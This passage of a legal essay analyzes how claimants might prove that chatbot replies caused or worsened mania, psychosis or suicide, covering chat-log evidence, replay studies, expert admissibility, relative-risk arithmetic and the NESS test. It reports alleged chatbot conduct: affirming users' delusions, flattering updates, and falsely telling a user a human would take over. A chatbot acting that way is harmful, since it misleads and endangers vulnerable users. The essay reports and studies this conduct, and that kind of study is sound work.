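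*Hastening* therefore does well under the but-for test. If Maya would otherwise have stayed well for another two years, the wrong caused this episode, and the relapse she would have had later affects only how much she can recover in damages. The two years are hard to prove, though. A psychiatrist can point to the length of her remission and how regularly she took her medication, but nobody can say exactly when she would have relapsed.

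*Deepening* requires a comparison of severity. The closest precedent is Soule v. General Motors, in which a driver said that a defect in her car had made her ankle injuries worse. GM had substantial evidence that the force of the crash would have broken her ankles anyway. The California Supreme Court held that GM was entitled to an explicit jury instruction that the defect was not a legal cause if the crash alone would have caused the same injuries, but it let the verdict stand because the error was harmless. A developer can make the same argument about a user who was manic before the first message. The chatbot did not cause the mania, but it may have turned a suspicion into a fixed delusion, or a two-week hospital stay into a ten-week one. California law recognizes such worsening as harm. In cases about toxic substances, a claimant may allege that exposure was a substantial factor in "bringing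 about, prolonging, or aggravating" an illness.

*Displacing help* fares worst, because the claimant has to prove both that she would have sought help without the chatbot and that the help would have worked. If the first is 70 percent likely and the second, given the first, is 60 percent likely, the chance of both is 42 percent. That is below the more-likely-than-not threshold, even though each step alone is above it. Jurors seldom multiply the probabilities themselves, but a defense lawyer can do so in closing argument.

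The harm can be defined too precisely. Almost any change to a long conversation would have changed the hour at which Maya went into the hospital, but nobody would call each message a cause of her illness. The definition of the harm has to match the loss she wants compensated. If she asks for lost wages, the question is whether she would still have had her job, and the exact date of admission matters only as far as it bears on that.

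### What a chat log can show

Most claimants who say that someone's words made them ill have to rely on memory, but a chatbot user may have a complete, dated log of the conversation. The log can show her condition at the start, and it records when she disclosed a diagnosis. That date matters because a developer can hardly be at fault for ignoring a diagnosis before she disclosed it.

The order of events is the most important evidence. If Maya wrote about a special mission before any reply suggested one, the idea was hers, and the remaining issue is whether the replies strengthened it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this kind of pattern on 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then compared a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced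 each other with one in which the user influenced the chatbot but not the reverse.

The two-way model fitted the messages far better. Its estimates imply that one delusional reply from a chatbot could raise the chance that a typical user sends a delusional message from about 5 percent to as much as 15 percent. Half of this effect faded in less than one turn. The chatbots' influence on their own later replies lasted about three times as long, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

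This helps claimants more than a study of general chatbot use would, because it isolates the effect of the replies they complain about. But it doesn't prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot may pick up hints of a delusion that the labels miss and state it openly before the user does. Its reply could then predict the user's next message without causing it. Radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily making anyone ill, and some psychiatrists think chatbots may be doing the same. The labels were also imperfect, since a majority of three human readers agreed only about two-thirds of the time when the system marked a user's message as delusional.

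Changes to the model are useful evidence because the user did not choose them. The Raines rely on OpenAI's February 2025 change to its rules on self-harm. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Memorial List Request in ChatGPT Suicide Lawsuit*, they allege that the share of Adam's chats with self-harm content rose from 1.6 percent in January to 17 percent in April. The share is better evidence than a count, which would have risen simply because he was chatting more. But comparing the weeks just before and after the change would be more informative, because January and April are far apart.

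Dates can also rule out a wrong as a but-for cause. OpenAI released its notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 and soon withdrew it. According to Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), this was less than three weeks after Adam's death. The update came out after he died, so it cannot have harmed him.

The lawyers who sought coordination told the San Francisco Superior Court that their eight suits involved the same product "and even version". If so, experts could check whether many users' messages changed after the same update, which would be hard to attribute to events in each person's life. But OpenAI repeatedly revised GPT-4o without changing its name, so the experts would need OpenAI's internal release records. Mehta's sample included 19 people, and the researchers did not know which model eight of them had used.

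Claimants also point to recovery after they stopped using a chatbot. Doctors use similar evidence when they withdraw a drug to see whether a side effect fades. Maya's recovery from mania would be poor evidence because she stopped chatting when she entered the hospital, where she also slept and went back on medication. Even if stopping the chatbot had been the only change, her recovery would show only that she did better without a chatbot, while the but-for test depends on how she would have done with a careful one.

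### What a log leaves out

A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so a surge in messages at 3 a.m. may be a symptom of the illness rather than its cause. This problem, called reverse causation, affects every argument based on use and symptoms rising together. Maya would need evidence that her heavy use began before her symptoms, perhaps from her phone, or from her employer or friends who noticed no change in the early weeks.

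The participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* selected themselves, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample cannot show how many people received the same replies and stayed well. Mehta's team studied essentially the same 19 people, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

A log also omits most of a person's life, including skipped pills, arguments at work and drinking, unless the user mentions them. For Maya, the pharmacy's record may matter more than any message. If she failed to collect her prescription in the second week and first complained about it to the chatbot in the fourth, the claim that its replies led her to stop taking it is hard to sustain.

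The chat log may be incomplete, because users delete chats and companies delete data on a schedule. In May 2025, a New York federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). A claimant with a psychiatric injury has the same reason to ask for preservation early. She should also ask for material she never saw on screen, including the company's hidden instructions to the model and anything its memory feature stored about her.

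### Replaying the conversation on a safer model

Because a chatbot is software, the parties can give the user's messages to a different model and read its replies, which is impossible with a human adviser. This addresses part of the but-for test directly by showing what a safer service would have told her.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to test how a different model would have replied. It used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models answer each user message. In the original conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, 86.2 percent of replies fell into the study's delusional category, which includes endorsing a delusion. Of GPT-5.4's replies, 15.6 percent did.

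If a claimant showed a jury those two numbers, the jury would also need a third, the 50.3 percent that the researchers got when they reran GPT-4o itself. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from rerunning the conversations, not from a safer design. One reason is that the researchers had chosen the conversations for their harmful content, so a second run of the same model would usually look better. Another is that the replay lacked the original service's hidden instructions and memory. A fair replay in court would have to include the original model as a control, run many times.

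The length of the replay also matters. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A developer's expert who replays only the last few exchanges may overestimate how well a safer model would have responded after eight weeks of conversation with Maya.

The more serious limitation is that the user's messages stay fixed. *DelusionEval* scored each new reply, discarded it, and returned to what the person had originally written for the next test. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) has the same limitation by design. It sent fifteen models an identical script of 30 daily messages in which a stressed and isolated man drifts toward psychosis. He writes the same words on day 12 whether the reply on day 11 challenged him or agreed with him, but a real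 person would respond differently. If a safer model had questioned Maya's mission in the second week, she might have dropped the subject, argued, or closed the app and looked for a more agreeable one. Everything she wrote afterward would have been different, so her actual later messages can't show how that conversation would have gone. The replay would also put the old model's replies into the new model's history, although the new model might never have led her to that point.

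One way around this is to simulate the user too. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posts of real people on Reddit and had them talk with three AI models for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased in the simulated users modeled on people who had often posted about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed level or declined in the rest. When the researchers adjusted the AI's replies to the current level of such language, the increase shrank substantially. This is the right kind of comparison for the but-for test because it compares a service with a safer version of itself.

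A simulation would still be weak evidence about Maya. Each simulated user was a small language model imitating five posts. Its word use had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.80 with the person it imitated and 0.61 to 0.70 with a randomly chosen person, so it captured writing style fairly well but hardly captured individual decisions. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims for the simulation. A simulation of Maya could generate plausible messages, but the jury needs to know whether she would have swallowed a pill.

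No party in the reported mental health suits appears to have offered a replay so far. The nearest parallel is in the New York copyright litigation, where the *New York Times* attached an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles to its complaint. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to order the newspaper to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)). Anyone who offers a replay in a psychiatric case should expect the same demands, including one for every run the expert left out. Access to the original model could also become a problem. Lawyers for plaintiffs in the mental health suits welcomed OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026),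 but their experts may need a preserved copy of it.

A replay is therefore better evidence that a safer design was feasible than that it would have kept Maya well. The original log may be more useful for the second point. The chatbot probably did disagree with Maya or suggest a doctor on some nights, and what she did next is evidence of how she responded to the kind of reply she says she should have received.

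### When the wrong is a failure to act

Jurors can imagine a conversation without a harmful reply, but if the chatbot failed to refer the user to help, they have to imagine both the referral and how the user would have responded. Robertson notes that a man who sues over a missing warning but admits he would not have read one will probably lose before the jury deliberates. General evidence about referrals does not help claimants much. Only about a fifth of the people in crisis on the Koko app said they were very likely to use one, which falls well short of showing that a user more likely than not would have. A claimant needs evidence that she in particular would have used a referral, such as a habit of calling her psychiatrist when she felt unwell.

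The omitted act must also be one that would have happened in Maya's conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticizes the companion chatbot laws in California and New York for missing distress that emerges indirectly and gradually, as hers did.

A false promise of help also complicates the but-for test, because there are two ways to correct it. According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. If OpenAI had a duty to provide a person, the jury imagines someone joining the conversation. If its only duty was to avoid the false statement, the jury imagines the same night without the message, and his parents must show that he would then have turned to someone else, which is much harder to prove.

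In Raine, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is powerful evidence against a claim that it should have referred him more often, since it is hard to believe that one more referral of the same kind would have saved him. It is much weaker evidence against the family's other allegations. If the wrong was validating his thoughts or discouraging him from letting his family see the signs, the jury asks what would have happened if ChatGPT had made the same referrals but not sent those replies. His failure to act on referrals mixed with such replies is poor evidence of what he would have done without those replies.

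The family can also argue that each referral he ignored made it more obvious that a stronger step was needed, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents. They would still have to prove that the stronger step would have prevented the harm.

OpenAI's own account may help the plaintiffs prove but-for causation. The company cites Adam's ignored cries for help to show that others failed him, but those cries also suggest that he might have accepted help if someone had offered it.

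## What the medical and statistical evidence can show

A jury can learn from a chat log what the chatbot told Maya and what she did next, but it needs scientific evidence to decide whether conversations like hers can worsen bipolar disorder. That is a question of general causation, which means whether something can cause a type of harm. Specific causation means whether it did so in a particular person. Claimants who sue over drugs and chemicals ordinarily have to prove both, and chatbot developers will expect the same of users who sue them.

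General causation is much easier to prove for some harms than for others. Randomized trials showed long ago that people with bipolar disorder relapse more often after they stop a drug such as lithium. If Maya proves that the chatbot's replies led her to stop her medication, established psychiatric research can explain the rest. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar case, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have known since the nineteenth century that bromide can cause psychosis. No comparable body of research explains how affirming replies could, on their own, turn a belief in a special mission into mania, so such claims depend most on the new studies of chatbot users.

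### How judges screen experts

An expert's opinion reaches the jury only if the judge admits it. The federal test comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a suit that blamed birth defects on the morning sickness drug Bendectin. The judge considers whether scientists can test the expert's theory and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, the method's error rate, and whether other scientists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the opinion is probably reliable. Expert opinions in Emily Lyons's suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death will have to meet this test.

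Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012) governs expert testimony in the coordinated California suits. In that case, a small dental implant company wanted an expert to testify that it had lost between roughly $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits, on the theory that it would otherwise have become a market leader. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert. Under Sargon, a judge must exclude opinions that rest on speculation or on material that cannot support them, but may not choose between two reasonable opinions. People v. Kelly (1976) also requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among scientists before a party can use it in court. OpenAI could invoke that rule to challenge evidence from replaying a user's conversation on a safer model.

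Doctors testifying on specific causation usually list the plausible causes of a patient's illness and rule them out one by one, though they need not eliminate every alternative. In Cooper v. Takeda (2015), a California appeal court held that a trial judge had wrongly struck out an expert's opinion that a diabetes drug caused bladder cancer in a man who had smoked. That expert could rely on studies in which the drug more than doubled the risk. Psychiatrists who testify about chatbots have no such studies. Many episodes of mania also have no identifiable trigger, so ruling out drugs, stress and missed medication would not leave the chatbot as the only remaining explanation.

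The forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects diagnosis to be straightforward in these cases and causation to be difficult. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), he compares the problem to the long dispute over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. He expects companies to argue reverse causation first.

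### Case reports and patient records

Pierre and colleagues describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old who worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been manic or psychotic. After about 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT told her it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces of him online, told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

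Her doctors had the chat logs, and they concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion to form and was not merely what the delusion was about. But she was also taking a prescription stimulant, had barely slept, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant, losing sleep while travelling and going back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5. A relapse on renewed exposure would normally support a causal claim, but here several possible causes returned together. Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that she might have become ill anyway. A developer could use the relapse as evidence that a less agreeable model would not have protected her.

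A case report can establish that a sequence of events occurred and that a causal explanation is plausible, but not how many people had similar conversations and stayed well. Doctors and courts also mean different things by "cause". In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. That conclusion would not defeat a claim in California, where a wrong can be a legal cause even if other causes contributed.

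*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of accounts, 185 reports that people submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, friends or partners wrote 90. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs.

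About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that is probably an undercount. The share was 54.7 percent among people writing about themselves and 8.9 percent among people writing about someone else, whose form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9 percent of the reports, but their independent ratings agreed only weakly, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If clinicians cannot reliably tell new illness from old in a written account, a complaint that describes a user as previously healthy needs medical records to support it.

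Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. Those months followed an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering and a change that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations, but Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that growing use could explain the timing. They present the reports as an early safety signal and say they draw no conclusions about cause or frequency. The reports came from people who thought a chatbot had harmed them and chose to write in, so nobody can use them to calculate how often such harm occurs.

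Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. These terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that 38 of those patients had possibly been harmed, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

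The Danish team could not know what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot, and staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbot use, so the study cannot establish cause or frequency. It does show that clinicians were recording the problem independently of lawsuits and news reports. Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots "risky if you have a severe mental illness". A doctor can sensibly advise caution on evidence that would not prove a legal claim, because the advice does a patient little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

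The largest records study so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a cohort study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28. In 18 of these patients, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. It had apparently set off symptoms in only 3 previously healthy patients.

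Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But people having a first psychotic episode may have been mentally ill before. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

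The study has no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots, so it yields no relative risk (the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people). The reviewers also defined their main category as use that worsened psychosis, so they judged causation for each patient from clinicians' notes. Claimants can fairly cite the study as evidence that amplification is the more common pattern, but not as an independent measurement of amplification.

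### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

OpenAI cautions that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could alter the estimates considerably. The true numbers could be higher or lower, because its detection system accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but also misses people who are ill and show no sign of it in what they type.

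Even an exact count could not show whether ChatGPT caused these signs, because a relative risk requires two rates and OpenAI published only one. If 0.07 percent of comparable people who do not use ChatGPT also showed the signs in a given week, ChatGPT would appear to have no effect. If the rate among non-users were 0.03 percent, ChatGPT might have more than doubled the risk, and if it were 0.10 percent, ChatGPT might be protecting people.

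A comparison rate is useful only if it comes from similar people and is measured in the same way. In the US government's 2023 household survey, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.15 percent, because the survey asked Americans about a whole year, while the 0.15 percent comes from one week of messages from around the world. Distressed people may also be more likely to open a chatbot at night, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot did them no harm.

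Bergson and colleagues found that 28 psychiatric patients, or 0.013 percent, had notes linking a chatbot to worsening psychosis over more than three years. OpenAI's figure is the share of all its users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. Because these figures measure different things, little follows from the claim by Bergson and colleagues that the two converge.

OpenAI may have records that would help show whether its changes to GPT-4o contributed to mania in users. Software companies often release an update to a random portion of their users first. If OpenAI did this with those changes, it could compare how many people in each group later showed signs of mania. Claimants have good reason to ask for these records.

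### Experiments with people and with simulated patients

Random assignment solves the problem that ill people may use chatbots more, because chance decides who gets which version. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint OpenAI and MIT trial that assigned people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial compared three versions (text, neutral voice and expressive voice) and three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal and open-ended). Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

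Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person talked, so something else could explain the link. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

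The missing group matters less than it seems for a lawsuit, because the but-for test also compares versions of a chatbot. Other features of the trial limit how well it applies to Maya. Its chatbot versions were not designed to differ in how readily they affirmed false beliefs. It measured questionnaire scores, not episodes of illness. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28, while the lawsuits describe people who talked for hours.

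*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted daily with Replika to people who played word games instead. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial followed 183 people for 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. This is some evidence against chatbots harming people in general, but a trial of that size could easily miss a severe reaction that affects one user in a thousand.

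Researchers have used simulated patients because ethics committees would not let them expose people with bipolar disorder to a chatbot that encourages delusions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania. Simulated users with psychosis and mania received the most concerning replies, and these became more concerning as the conversations went on. Simulated healthy users who made the same kinds of request received significantly less concerning replies.

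The automated ratings seem reasonably reliable. They correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation among the clinicians themselves. But the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often real patients receive such replies. The study supports a claim that some chatbots behave worst with the users who are most at risk, which bears on whether the design was defective and whether harm was foreseeable. Other evidence is needed to establish the medical link between a chatbot's replies and a user's illness.

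### Kindling an illness or inducing one

Many psychiatrists suspect that chatbots aggravate or set off illness in people who are already susceptible, and rarely cause it in people who are not. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, expected a wave of new patients when the news reports began, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he described four roles for a chatbot. It can amplify an existing illness, help write a story that leads the user to risky acts, become the subject of a delusion, or, very rarely in his view, trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it.

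His examples show that a patient's use of a chatbot does little to establish causation. A person who is developing schizophrenia may believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop the illness even without the chatbot. Another person manages a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and cuts them off from friends. Both patients talk to their doctors about AI, but only the second has a strong claim that the chatbot made a difference.

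*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) argues that so many people use chatbots that clinics would be seeing far more cases if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy people. This is a good argument against a large effect, but it is weak against a small one. A 2019 review led by the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma put the incidence of psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million users would have more than 210,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots caused none. If chatbots caused another 10,000, the total would rise by about 5 percent, which no single clinic would notice.

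Nielsen and Osler also object to the phrase "AI psychosis". It covers people whose existing illness worsened, people who fell ill for the first time and people who merely hold odd beliefs about a chatbot, and these groups may need different treatment. It also classifies patients by the content of their delusions. People had delusions about technology long before radio and television. In 1810 James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an air loom was controlling him, but psychiatrists do not name a psychosis after the loom. Nielsen and Osler think "AI-induced psychosis" is worse because it implies a cause. They compare it to speaking of "job loss psychosis", when a lost job is at most one influence on a person who was already predisposed.

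*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because a causal relationship between chatbot use and psychosis is not yet established. Research on the subject is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on such harms, only seven of which focused on psychosis, and described that literature as heavily conceptual.

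An expert witness is better off avoiding the phrase, because a defense lawyer will ask for its diagnostic criteria and it has none. A psychiatrist can instead testify that Maya had a manic episode of bipolar disorder, a diagnosis with established criteria, and then explain what the chatbot contributed to it, so that only the cause is in dispute.

The kindling view weakens claims like those of Allan Brooks and the family of Mathias Habib, and strengthens those of people with a documented diagnosis, such as Michael Lines and John Jacquez. But even Lines and Jacquez need a way to show that a chatbot probably worsened their illness, not just that it can worsen such an illness.

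### The doubling rule

When researchers do know a relative risk, they can use it to estimate the probability that a chatbot's design caused one person's relapse. Suppose 100 people with bipolar disorder use a careful chatbot for a year and 20 relapse. Another 100 comparable people use a chatbot that affirms their delusions, and 30 relapse. About 20 of those 30 would have relapsed anyway, so 10 relapses are extra. If all we know about a claimant is that she is one of the 30, the chance that the design caused her relapse is 10 in 30, or 33 percent.

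In general, if the risk is *p*₀ without the wrong and *p*₁ with it, the extra share of cases among the exposed is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. The relative risk, RR, is *p*₁/*p*₀. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*₀ gives:

probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

The probability that the wrong caused the harm is above 50 percent only when the relative risk is greater than 2. This is the source of the rule of thumb that a wrong probably caused the harm if it more than doubled the risk. If 50 of 100 people using the careless chatbot relapsed, compared with 20 percent of a comparison group, the relative risk would be 2.5 and the probability 60 percent.

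| Relapse with careful chatbot | Relapse with careless chatbot | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 1.67 | 40% |

When the Bendectin case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court applied California's standard of proof and held that the claimants' statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. It accepted that a smaller increase in risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the particular claimant.

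The formula's result is only as reliable as the relative risk used in it. A relative risk that compares chatbot users with non-users makes the wrong comparison, and one that reflects sicker people using chatbots more does not measure causation. Even a sound relative risk can mislead in two ways that matter for people who were already ill.

The formula can miss harm when a chatbot makes a relapse happen sooner. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would relapse in the second year of a study, and a careless chatbot brings all 40 relapses forward into the first year. A researcher who counts relapses after two years finds 40 in the chatbot group and 40 in the comparison group. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although all 40 people lost healthy time. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have made this objection since the 1980s. In the example where relapses rose from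 20 to 30, the chatbot may also have hastened some of the 20 that were coming anyway, so 33 percent is a minimum. A jury cannot use the formula to work out how far the true figure exceeds that minimum. Maya would need other evidence, such as her four stable years.

The other problem with a relative risk is that it averages over users whose risks differ. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 900 have been well for years and relapse at a rate of 3 percent whichever chatbot they use. The other 100 have recently been unwell, and the careless chatbot raises their risk from 10 to 30 percent. Overall, relapses rise from 37 to 57, a relative risk of about 1.5, and the probability of causation is 35 percent. It is 67 percent for the vulnerable 100 and zero for the other 900. A claimant should therefore look for research on people like herself. She should also expect a challenge if her expert chose the subgroup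 after seeing the results, because searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up one with a high relative risk by chance.

Severely ill people face a further obstacle, shown in the last row of the table. If 60 percent of a group would relapse anyway, the risk cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The probability of causation for a member of that group therefore cannot exceed 40 percent, however harmful the chatbot's responses were. A study that counts relapses will always favor the developer in such a case, so the severity and length of the episode are better evidence.

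### What drug cases suggest

The argument that the illness came first has come up for decades in disputes over prescription drugs, most directly over antidepressants, which doctors prescribe to people already at risk of suicide. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 24 trials in which more than 4,400 children and adolescents received either an antidepressant or a placebo. About 4 percent of those on the drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

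In the antidepressant trials behind the FDA's warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior in young patients, participants were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Both groups had the same disorders, so illness could not explain why the risk was about twice as high on the drug. Chatbot research has no comparable trials yet. Even a relative risk of 2 gives a probability of exactly 50 percent that the drug caused a particular patient's symptoms, which falls just short of proof in a civil case. The FDA still required its strongest warning on the packaging, because a regulator can act on a risk that would not prove causation for any single patient. A jury could likewise find that a developer should have warned users, even if the evidence is too weak to prove that the missing warning harmed one of them.

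The antidepressant data also show that an average can combine opposite effects in different groups. When the FDA later analyzed trials in adults, it found a higher risk in those under 25, no increase in the middle-aged and a lower risk in people 65 and over. An expert who applied the pediatric figure to a 70-year-old would have predicted an increase in risk where the trials found a decrease.

The litigation over Neurontin, Pfizer's brand of the anti-seizure drug gabapentin, shows how much proof a judge may require before letting experts testify. Families alleged that the drug had led patients to suicide. In 2008 the FDA pooled 199 trials of eleven anti-seizure drugs and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in 0.43 percent of patients on a drug and 0.24 percent on placebo, a relative risk of about 1.8. Pfizer objected that the result covered the whole class of drugs and did not show a risk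 from gabapentin. In 2009 Judge Patti Saris of the federal court in Boston still allowed the families' experts to testify on general causation. The experts had combined the FDA's analysis with a plausible biological mechanism and reports of patients whose symptoms appeared on the drug, faded when they stopped and returned when they restarted.

A relative risk of 1.8 gives a probability of causation of only 44 percent, so the families still needed individual evidence about each death. Evidence that a court admits may also fail to persuade jurors, as in 2010, when a Nashville jury found for Pfizer in a widow's suit over her husband's suicide.

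Chatbot claimants could assemble the same kinds of evidence, but each piece is currently weaker. They have a plausible mechanism in the reinforcement of delusions, and case reports such as Ms. A's, though her relapse had too many other possible causes to count for much. They lack pooled trials, but researchers could fill that gap without giving patients a dangerous product. They could invite people with bipolar disorder who already use a chatbot to keep using it, add stronger safeguards for a randomly chosen half, and count relapses over the following year. No participant would face more risk than before unless the safeguards themselves did harm.

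Juries may decide these cases before researchers run that trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to a plaintiff who alleged that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive, although researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Jurors in such cases hear about internal company documents and one person's life as well as statistical averages, and California law does not require them to calculate a relative risk.

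## Substantial factor and material contribution

The but-for test fails when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it, and courts have relaxed the test in some of these cases. Lawyers for chatbot users have an interest in these exceptions because a mental illness usually has several interacting causes, and it is hard to prove what would have happened without a particular one.

### Two fires and the NESS test

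In the textbook example, a railway and a farmer each carelessly start a fire. The fires reach a house together, and either alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, neither the railway nor the farmer caused the loss, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway. The owner would therefore recover nothing, although she could have recovered her full loss if just one of them had been careless.

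In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), a fire started by a locomotive had apparently merged with other fires of uncertain origin before reaching the plaintiff's land. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the railway because the jury could find that the locomotive's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the idea behind a more exact test in 1959, and the American law professor Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s and named it the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the harm. The railway's fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house, even leaving out the farmer's fire. Without the railway's fire, the timber and wind would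 not have been enough, so the railway's fire was a cause. The same reasoning makes the farmer's fire a cause.

The NESS test also covers causes that work only in combination. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder becomes manic whenever any two of three triggers coincide: lost sleep, missed medication, and a chatbot that affirms her delusions. All three happen in the same week. If any one had been missing, the other two would still have made her manic, so none was a cause under the but-for test. All three were causes under the NESS test, because each was a necessary element of a sufficient pair.

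This defines a cause but does not help prove one. A fire investigator can often say whether one fire would have been enough to cause the damage, but no psychiatrist can list the combinations of triggers that would make a particular patient manic.

### California's substantial factor test

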